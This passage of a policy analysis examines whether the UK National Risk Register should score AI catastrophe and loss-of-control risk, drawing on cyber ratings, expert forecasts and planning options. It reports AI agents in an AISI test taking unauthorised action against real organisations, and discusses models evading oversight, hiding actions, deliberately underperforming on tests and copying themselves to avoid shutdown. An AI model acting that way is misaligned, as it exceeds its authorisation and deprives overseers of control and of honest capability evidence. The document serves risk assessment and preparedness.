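AI can still affect the matrix indirectly. Each time the government updates the register, the departments responsible for acute risks must show how chronic risks, including AI, interact with those risks and make them worse. For example, the 2025 analysis links AI to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) attacks because someone might use it to design a biological weapon. The department that rates those attacks must therefore consider whether AI has made them more likely or more harmful.

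The published score doesn't show how much AI affects the likelihood rating for larger-scale CBRN attacks. That rating appears to have fallen in 2026, so officials may have thought AI's effect was small, or other evidence may have outweighed it.

Cyber attacks are the government's main example of a risk that AI is making worse. Its 2026 guide explains that AI can automate attacks, which makes them faster and more efficient and allows less skilled people to carry them out. Defence Online (2026) reported in July that AI was making cyber attacks more sophisticated and more widespread. Yet "cyber attacks on infrastructure" seems to have the same rating in 2026 as in 2023, with an impact score of 3 and a 5–25% chance over two years.

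The average likelihood score for cyber attacks on infrastructure could stay the same even if AI had greatly increased the danger. The 2023 register described attacks on seven kinds of infrastructure, including gas, transport and telecommunications, and the 2026 edition added water and data infrastructure. If each of these nine attacks had a 6% chance over two years, and AI doubled it to 12%, the chance of at least one would rise from 43% to 68%, assuming the attacks were independent. But each attack would still score 4 for likelihood, so the average wouldn't change.

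AI's ability to carry out cyber attacks is also changing quickly compared with the two-year window. Woollacott (2026), in *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*, reports that AISI first estimated that the length of cyber tasks AI can complete on its own was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 the doubling time had fallen to under five months, and the strongest models released since then were improving even faster. Over two years, task length would grow eightfold if it doubled every eight months and 28-fold if it doubled every five. The likelihood of a successful attack need not rise as fast, since defenders can use AI too, but an estimate of it made at the start of the window could soon be out of date.

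### Why a minister could call a breach "extremely likely"

On 3 November 2026 the UK's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, told a conference that "a cyber breach incident is extremely likely in the UK". *UK AI minister says a serious cyber breach is 'extremely likely'* (Stan, 2026) reports that he meant both the public and private sectors and thought neither was ready. The intelligence yardstick doesn't include "extremely likely", but its nearest term, "highly likely", means 80–90%. The register's 5–25% likelihood for cyber attacks on infrastructure looks much lower.

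The two statements are compatible because they describe different events. Narayan was talking about a serious breach of any organisation. The register rates reasonable worst-case attacks on infrastructure, where an impact score of 3 means 41–200 deaths or hundreds of millions of pounds in costs.

Suppose, for illustration, that the UK has two serious breaches a year on average and that one in thirty is as bad as the register's worst-case scenario. If breaches happen independently, the chance of at least one serious breach in two years is about 98% and the chance of at least one as bad as the scenario is about 12%, so Narayan and the register would both be right.

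*Cyber chief*, a warning the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) issued the same day, is closer to the register's scenario. It warned that the UK was facing AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within two years, the same window the register uses for attacks. But it did not specify how much harm to expect, and an attack can fail or do only minor damage. The NCSC also said that cheap technology had left organisations exposed, and The Straits Times' *UK must expect AI-powered attack on critical infrastructure within two years* (2026) reported the NCSC's view that China was probably best equipped to carry out such attacks. These points cover vulnerability and capability, but a likelihood score also requires a judgement about whether China would want to attack.

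Later that month, a cyber attack forced services at the Department for Work and Pensions offline. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) reports that the prime minister, Andy Burnham, thought the speed and nature of the attack suggested that AI tools had enabled it, although investigations were continuing. The attack fits Narayan's prediction, but it doesn't show that the register's rating was too low, because a few days without some government services may be much less harmful than the worst case officials scored.

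### Loss of control

In February 2026 Jarvis was asked in a parliamentary question whether the next edition of the register would include scenarios in which people lose control of AI. He replied, without saying yes or no, that the government kept all the register's risks under review and that the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology had its own AI risk register, which included such scenarios.

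The department's register does not appear to be public, but Jarvis said it covers the full range of AI risks to national security, defence, the economy and society. It may have grown out of the central function for monitoring AI risks that ministers promised in a 2023 white paper. His answer did not describe the loss-of-control scenarios or give any likelihoods or time window. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether officials have scored these scenarios or, if they have, whether they put the chance nearer 0.01% or 10%.

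The choice of register also matters because both national and local planners use the National Security Risk Assessment. Jarvis did not say whether the AI risk register is used in national or local planning. If it isn't, a hospital or local council may have no official AI scenario to prepare for.

The next edition, published in July, added seven risks, none of which was a loss of control over AI. Four were cyber attacks or digital failures: a cyber attack on water infrastructure, a cyber attack on data infrastructure, a disruption of data infrastructure from other causes, and a general "digital resilience failure". A loss-of-control incident could have similar effects, so plans for those four risks might help. The classified assessment could also contain an AI scenario that isn't in the public version.

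Ministers have also not always been clear about what loss of control means. Another question in February was about how the science department defined it and whether other departments used the same definition. Narayan's reply, also titled *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), gave no definition. He said many experts took the possibility seriously, and described AISI's research into whether models could evade human control and whether they would tend to do so. He also mentioned a programme providing up to £27 million for research into making AI systems behave as people intend.

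By October the government had briefly described loss of control, in the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026), as a risk "where autonomous AI systems evade human oversight". This description is clearer, but it doesn't specify how long the systems must evade oversight or how much harm they must do.

An incident in July 2026 shows why those details matter. The AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing the hacking abilities of AI agents, which are systems that can carry out long tasks with little supervision. It gave them internet access and turned off some safety filters. AISI's *Incident Report* records that in 10 of 122 attempts at one challenge (8%), an agent took unauthorised action against real people or organisations. AISI contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it.

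This might count as a loss of control under the October description, because the agents acted outside their instructions before anyone noticed. Under a stricter definition, which also requires that people can't readily regain control, it was only a near miss. The chance of an event that meets the October description over five years must be close to 100%, since one has already happened. An event that meets the stricter definition could be far less likely, so a likelihood score would mean very little unless officials specified which definition they were using.

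The Cabinet Office's announcement also treats AI much more like an acute risk than earlier documents did. The NCSC and AISI are working out how to respond to incidents involving AI agents. The government thinks these incidents could develop faster and spread more widely than the emergencies it usually prepares for. Officials are also considering whether to strengthen the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill to protect essential services from loss of control, and how to identify and report near misses. Near-miss reports could eventually help officials estimate likelihood, as records of spillway damage help engineers estimate the chance of a dam collapse.

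This is emergency planning for a type of event that has no entry in the public register, which shows that the government can prepare for a danger without first giving it a likelihood score. However, planners have no published worst case to use in deciding how large an incident to prepare for.

### The warnings of November 2026

At the end of November, AISI's directors sent the prime minister a letter about the risks (de Zoete and Burnikell, *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*, 2026). Burnham had it published the next day, when he appeared before a committee of MPs. The directors believed, though they were "highly uncertain", that AI's capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them. This was the letter's main conclusion, as quoted in the Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global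 action* (2026).

They gave two main reasons. AI companies were increasingly using AI to build their next models, so the prospect of AI improving itself without human involvement had come "a lot closer in recent months". Current safety techniques also had significant limitations, and no reliable evidence showed that they would be adequate for much more capable systems.

This is a serious warning from the government's own specialists, but readers can't translate its conclusion into a likelihood band, because "could" is compatible with a chance of 0.1% or 50%. The conclusion also describes a trend instead of an event. Capabilities might outpace oversight for years without causing an emergency, or an emergency might soon follow. To score the danger, officials would have to choose a specific event, such as a group of AI agents disabling part of the country's infrastructure, and a period in which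 it might happen.

An earlier paper, written by the Government Office for Science in 2023, came closer to giving a likelihood. It considered whether AI might threaten humanity's existence and, as quoted by TechRound, reported that many experts saw a risk with "very low likelihood and few plausible routes to being realised". The register also uses "very low" for events such as a civil nuclear accident with a chance of under 0.2% over five years. But the experts were not using the register's scale, and the quotation gives no time period. An existential catastrophe would also be much rarer than a loss-of-control incident that the country could recover from.

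The technology has also changed a lot since 2023, so the expert opinion from that year is weak evidence of what experts would think today. The UK Government wrote, in research presenting five scenarios for 2030, that AI would need better accuracy, reasoning, planning and memory before autonomous agents could do more than basic tasks without human oversight. By July 2026, agents were capable enough to take sustained action against real organisations during a test.

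Burnham told MPs that the world was approaching "a dangerous tipping point". He announced a new Cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair, and called for an international agreement that would keep people in control of AI. The agreement would also require developers to tell governments about risks and report incidents quickly, and would let independent experts check how well they managed those risks. The UK will seek this agreement during its presidency of the G20 in 2027.

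The prime minister's statement did not mention the National Risk Register, and the government does not appear to have announced an AI entry since. It could add one without waiting for a complete new assessment, because departments can now update individual risks when the evidence changes. It could also add one when it adopts the new methods due from 2027.

### AI in other countries' assessments

The United States has given AI a more prominent place than the UK has. RAND's 2024 assessment under the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act treated AI as one of six sources of catastrophic risk, alongside dangers such as nuclear war. The UK lists AI among its chronic risks, which also include plant pests and skills shortages.

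The American assessment also looked 30 years ahead, which gives a rare danger a higher probability than the UK's shorter windows do. If an AI catastrophe had a constant 0.05% chance each year, its chance would be 0.1% over two years, 0.25% over five and 1.5% over 30, which would score 1, 2 and 3 on the UK's likelihood scale. The chance is unlikely to stay constant while AI is advancing so quickly, so a short window could miss even more of the risk than this example suggests.

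US intelligence agencies take a different approach to AI in their Annual Threat Assessment, published in March 2026. According to Kozlowskyj (2026), in *2026 US Annual Threat Assessment*, the agencies identified AI and quantum computing as central to national security and China as the most prominent competitor. They treat AI mainly as a source of national power and see the danger as a rival gaining an advantage. Both American assessments treat AI as important, but they support somewhat different policies, because a country that worries most about falling behind may want to develop AI faster, while one that worries about losing control may want to slow down.

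European assessments have generally given less attention to catastrophes of this kind, and Boyd and Wilson criticised the same omission in national assessments more widely. If a European government rated an AI-enabled attack, its rating might not be comparable with a British score, because Norway gives no likelihood for deliberate acts and Switzerland rates only their plausibility. Ratings of an unintended loss of control would be easier to compare, because both countries estimate how often accidents happen, but officials would have to make that estimate without a long record of past cases.

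## Whether an AI catastrophe can be given a likelihood band

The case for scoring an AI catastrophe depends on four claims: that officials can define it as a single event, that they have enough evidence to choose a band even if they can't defend an exact percentage, that a window of two or five years suits the danger, and that a score would help people prepare. The choice of event and time window can change the score as much as the evidence can, though critics tend to focus on the evidence.

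### Defining the event

Not every AI danger fits the register's definition of an acute risk. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) treats sudden and gradual loss of control as separate risks. The House of Lords Library similarly distinguished passive from active loss of control in a briefing for a January 2026 debate. Passive loss of control happens when people stop overseeing AI properly because its decisions are too fast or complex to follow, or because competition pushes them to automate too much. Active loss of control happens when AI systems undermine human control, for example by hiding what they are doing.

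A gradual loss of control has no clear starting date, so it belongs with the chronic risks. Officials could define a sudden loss of control as an event, but they would have to specify its severity. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025), from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, places scenarios on two axes: how many people they affect and how badly, and how hard the harm is to interrupt. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) separates incidents in which regaining control would be extremely costly from those in which it would be impossible. The two need different preparation, because if nobody could regain control, only measures taken beforehand would help, such as limiting what an AI system could attack.

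A usable scenario might be that AI agents acting without authorisation disable hospital and payment systems across the UK, more than 200 people die, and operators need at least a week to regain control. Outsiders could check afterwards whether that had happened. Such a narrow scenario leaves out most of the ways AI could cause a disaster, but officials could do as Dutch analysts do and estimate the chance of any event of the same kind with similarly serious consequences. They would still need a separate scenario for a loss of control that nobody could reverse.

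### The government's objection, tested on nuclear war and pandemics

The UK government objects to scoring chronic risks because they are "systemic and enduring". "Enduring" is a good reason not to score a gradual trend, but it doesn't apply to an event with a starting date. "Systemic" is a weaker reason, because officials already score events whose effects would spread through whole economies.

Nuclear miscalculation is the closest comparison. In this scenario, one state misreads another's intentions and launches a nuclear strike, which leads to a limited nuclear war that doesn't involve the UK or its allies. No war of this kind has ever happened, so officials have no past frequency on which to base a likelihood. Its effects would also be systemic. The Cabinet Office's online entry, *Nuclear miscalculation not involving the UK*, lists famine, a dramatic rise in British food prices and high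 levels of migration as expected effects. The UK Government's *National Risk Register 2025 edition* (2025) omits the famine and describes economic disruption, migration and possible tension among communities in Britain with ties to the region.

Officials nevertheless gave the scenario a 5–25% chance in 2025 and lowered it to 1–5% in 2026. They have better evidence for it than for AI, since they can study decades of crises and false alarms between nuclear powers, and the weapons change slowly. Weaker evidence is a reason to give AI a wider range and a lower confidence rating, but it seems a poor reason to give no rating when the government published one for a war without precedent and changed it 18 months later.

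The pandemic entry is a less helpful comparison because forecasters can count past pandemics, while nobody can make a similar count of AI catastrophes. Even a pandemic caused by an unknown pathogen is a familiar type of event. Samotsvety (2024), a group of forecasters, looked for years in the past century when a pandemic killed more than about 0.012% of the world's population, equivalent to a million people today. They found 12 such years, in four separate runs. Four pandemics in 100 years suggest a 4% annual chance, or 33.5% over ten years, which the forecasters then considered adjusting for better treatments, increased travel and other changes. The same rate gives about 18% over five years, which is inside the register's 5–25% band, though the UK's scenario is far deadlier.

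### What the forecasts imply

Officials would therefore have to rely heavily on expert judgement. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports a survey from May and June 2026 of AI experts, members of the public and "superforecasters" (people with strong forecasting records). One question was about AI directly causing the deaths of more than 10% of the world's population within a five-year period. The median expert put the chance by 2030 at 0.08% if AI progressed slowly and remained a capable assistant, and at 1% if it progressed rapidly and could match or surpass the best humans at mental and physical tasks.

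Another question was about an AI-driven event that killed at least 50 people or did at least $100 billion of damage. The median expert gave this a 62% chance by 2050 and, if it did happen, a 25% chance of happening by 2031. Multiplying the two gives about a 16% chance by 2031.

MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* presents much higher figures from 272 experts. On average, they gave 18 of 24 AI risks more than a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030 if organisations and governments took no extra precautions. Even with practical, cost-effective precautions, they put every one of the 24 above 5%. All of these forecasts cover roughly five years, so they convert easily to UK scores:

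| Forecast | Event | Chance | UK likelihood score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow AI progress | AI kills more than 10% of humanity by 2030 | 0.08% | 1 |
| Rapid AI progress | AI kills more than 10% of humanity by 2030 | 1% | Boundary of 2 and 3 |
| Smaller event | At least 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage by 2031 | About 16% | 4 |
| 18 of 24 AI risks | Over a million deaths, over $100 billion of damage, or comparable harm by 2030 | Over 10% | 4 or 5 |

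The forecasts cover almost the whole scale, but much of the spread comes from differences between the events being forecast. The MIT study's definition of catastrophe includes the collapse of privacy or democratic norms, which might not be an emergency on any particular day. Its financial threshold doesn't require an emergency either. Americans reported nearly $21 billion in cybercrime losses to the FBI in 2025, and even at that rate the total would pass $100 billion within five years. The study also reports means, which a few very high answers can raise, while the Forecasting Research Institute reports medians.

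The score for an AI catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity depends on how likely rapid progress is. If the slow and rapid scenarios were the only possibilities, a chance of rapid progress above about 13% would push the overall chance by 2030 past 0.2% and raise the score from 1 to 2. Narayan told Parliament in March 2026 that the government was preparing for the possibility of very rapid progress, but did not say how likely he thought it was.

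Medians also hide disagreement between individuals. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes an earlier project with 22 participants who disagreed about the danger. The concerned group put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptical group put it at 0.12%. Spread evenly from 2026, those figures become about 1.5% and 0.008% over five years, which score 3 and 1. Even the sceptics' figure is above the UK assessment's old minimum for including an accident, about 0.005% over five years.

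*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists more extreme estimates of the chance of "doom", from under 0.01% by the AI researcher Yann LeCun to 99.9% by the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. If both estimates covered the period to 2100 and the annual chance were constant, LeCun's would score 1 or fall below the old minimum, and Yampolskiy's would score 5. But some people use "doom" to mean human extinction and others include a permanent loss of human power, so the estimates aren't strictly comparable.

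*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that surveys may include too many researchers who are optimistic about what AI can achieve, and that different wording can produce substantially different answers. Forecasts of small probabilities may be especially unreliable. In a comment on *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, someone involved in that forecasting tournament noted that researchers have studied such forecasts very little.

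Small errors may not change the score, since 0.3% and 0.8% both score 2. But a tenfold error would usually move it by one or two bands. If officials first choose which event to rate, the evidence therefore seems good enough to support a range of two or three bands, but not a single band.

The forecasts also cover the whole world. A catastrophe that killed a tenth of humanity would almost certainly affect the UK, but an event that killed 50 people probably would not. If one in ten of the smaller events did that much harm in the UK, the 16% would become 1.6%, and the score would fall from 4 to 3.

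### How timing changes the score

Officials who started from a long-run forecast would have to decide how much of the risk falls within the window. Suppose, purely for illustration, that they accept a 5% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100, which is 74 years from 2026. The conversion formula used earlier for time windows gives:

| When the risk falls | Chance over five years | Score | Chance over two years | Score |
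|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evenly until 2100 | 0.35% | 2 | 0.14% | 1 |
| Half of it in the next ten years | 1.3% | 3 | 0.5% | 2 |
| One-twentieth of it in the next ten years | 0.13% | 1 | 0.05% | 1 |

The 5% is the same in every row, but the score can be 1, 2 or 3. Moving half the risk into the next ten years raises the five-year chance from 0.35% to 1.3%. To get the same increase with the risk spread evenly, officials would have to raise the 5% to about 17%. Two people can therefore agree about how dangerous AI is this century and give it different scores, or disagree and give it the same score.

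Experts disagree about timing. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), artificial general intelligence (AGI) means roughly an affordable AI system that outperforms most professionals at nearly all their non-physical tasks. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree it existed before 2100. Assuming that happened, the median expert put the chance at 25% by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. A catastrophe might not need AGI, but someone who expects AGI in 2035 will probably put more of the risk in the next ten years than someone who expects it in 2065.

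A longer window would capture more of a rising risk. CSER's *Extreme Risks and the UK National Resilience Strategy*, from a Cambridge research centre on existential risk, urged the government to look well beyond two years for similar reasons. But AI is hard to forecast even over a few months. In the spring 2026 survey, the median expert expected that by the end of the year AI would have an 80% success rate on software tasks that take a human expert 3.4 hours. On 8 May, before the survey closed, the evaluation organisation METR reported a model that could manage 3 hours and 6 minutes. Officials should probably trust a two-year estimate more than a five-year one, but they could publish both to show whether they expect the risk to rise.

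### Malicious or non-malicious

Under the current rules, the window for an AI system that acts on its own depends on whether officials call the risk malicious. The 2025 register defines malicious risks as threats from "malign actors who seek to do us harm". The risk would clearly be malicious if someone deliberately built a system to resist control, but a system might also resist control because its developers accidentally trained it to pursue the wrong goal. Sir Ken McCallum, the head of MI5, said in October 2025 that AI "may never 'mean' us harm" but that ignoring its potential to cause harm would be reckless.

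Nuclear miscalculation raises a similar problem, because a government would launch the missiles on purpose but for a mistaken reason. The published entry doesn't state the period its rating covers. The 2026 rating means an annual chance of 0.2–1% if that period is five years, or 0.5–2.5% if it is two years.

For AI, the best solution may be to set aside the question of malice. AI changes quickly whether or not anyone intends harm, so the government's reason for using a two-year window for attacks also applies to AI. Officials could also use much of their method for attacks, judging whether an AI system could escape control, whether it would tend to try, and how vulnerable its targets were. The AI Security Institute already studies the first two.

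### Whether a score would improve preparation

Much of the practical work of preparing for an AI catastrophe doesn't depend on a likelihood. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), which the UK government commissioned, studies how to respond if people lose control of an AI system. According to the House of Lords Library's summary, it recommends a shared definition, criteria for detecting an incident, clear procedures for escalating it, and containment measures that developers prepare in advance. These would be useful whether the chance was 0.1% or 10%. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (2024) similarly draws on counter-terrorism and pandemic planning, in which experts prepare for threats without knowing exactly what form they will take or when they will come.

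Likelihood matters more when the government decides how much to spend. If a catastrophe killed 10% of the UK's 67 million people, 6.7 million would die. If the likelihood by 2030 were 0.08%, the median expert's estimate for slow progress, the expected loss would be about 5,400 deaths. If the likelihood were 1%, the expected loss would be 67,000 deaths, which is within the range of 42,000 to 210,000 for the register's pandemic. The government would have good reason to prepare in both cases, but on very different scales.

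This comparison is possible only with the percentages, not with a score alone. A score of 1 might even do harm if departments took it as permission to put off planning, which the Covid-19 Inquiry worried about for unlikely risks in general. But leaving AI off the matrix could have the same effect, since planners may assume that a danger without an entry isn't worth their time.

### Alternatives to a single score

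Alternatively, officials could show the likelihood of an AI catastrophe as a range across several bands, using the uncertainty lines they already draw for individual risks. The range could run from under 0.2% to slightly over 1%. This would be more honest than a single score, but it would work only if officials had defined the event and explained what the range meant. Otherwise, readers couldn't tell whether its width reflected weak evidence, disagreement between experts or a mixture of milder and deadlier scenarios.

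The government could also publish a planning scenario without a score, as it already does for some of the gravest dangers. The 2025 register describes a missile and cyber attack on the UK and an attack on a NATO ally, but places neither on the public matrix. The government's *Chronic Risks Analysis* encourages organisations to write their own scenarios and follow the effects for up to 20 years. Its example combines AI-designed ransomware with a shortage of skilled staff to defend against it.

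Other governments have started to plan in this way. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) reports that China's national emergency plan of February 2025 lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes, cyberattacks and epidemics. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes exercises in Germany, the Netherlands and France, each with 15 to 20 senior officials playing cabinet members in a simulated AI crisis. Such an exercise can reveal that nobody has the authority to shut down a data centre, even if the participants disagree about how likely the crisis is. But a scenario without a likelihood rating gives a finance ministry little help in deciding whether to spend money on AI risks or flood defences.

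A third approach is to agree in advance what will happen when AI reaches a measured level of capability. For instance, if tests showed that a model could copy itself to outside computers and avoid being shut down, departments might have a month to reassess the risk, and electricity companies might have to check that they could run their networks manually. Such triggers would suit a fast-moving technology better than a fixed timetable would. They would also help officials judge whether AI was following the slow or the rapid path, which greatly affects the forecasts.

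Capability tests can show that a model is able to evade control, but not that it would, and the House of Lords Library notes that AI systems might deliberately underperform on tests to hide what they can do. A trigger also needs a planned response to be useful. The Future Society's *AI Security Policy* points out that California, New York and the EU now require companies to report AI incidents, but that no US federal plan covers what happens when a system crosses a dangerous capability threshold.

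The government could combine these options. It could publish a scenario now, which requires no agreement about likelihood, and attach triggers for reassessing it. It could add a likelihood range once departments had agreed on the event and the time window. The range should then appear on the main matrix as well as on the risk's own page.
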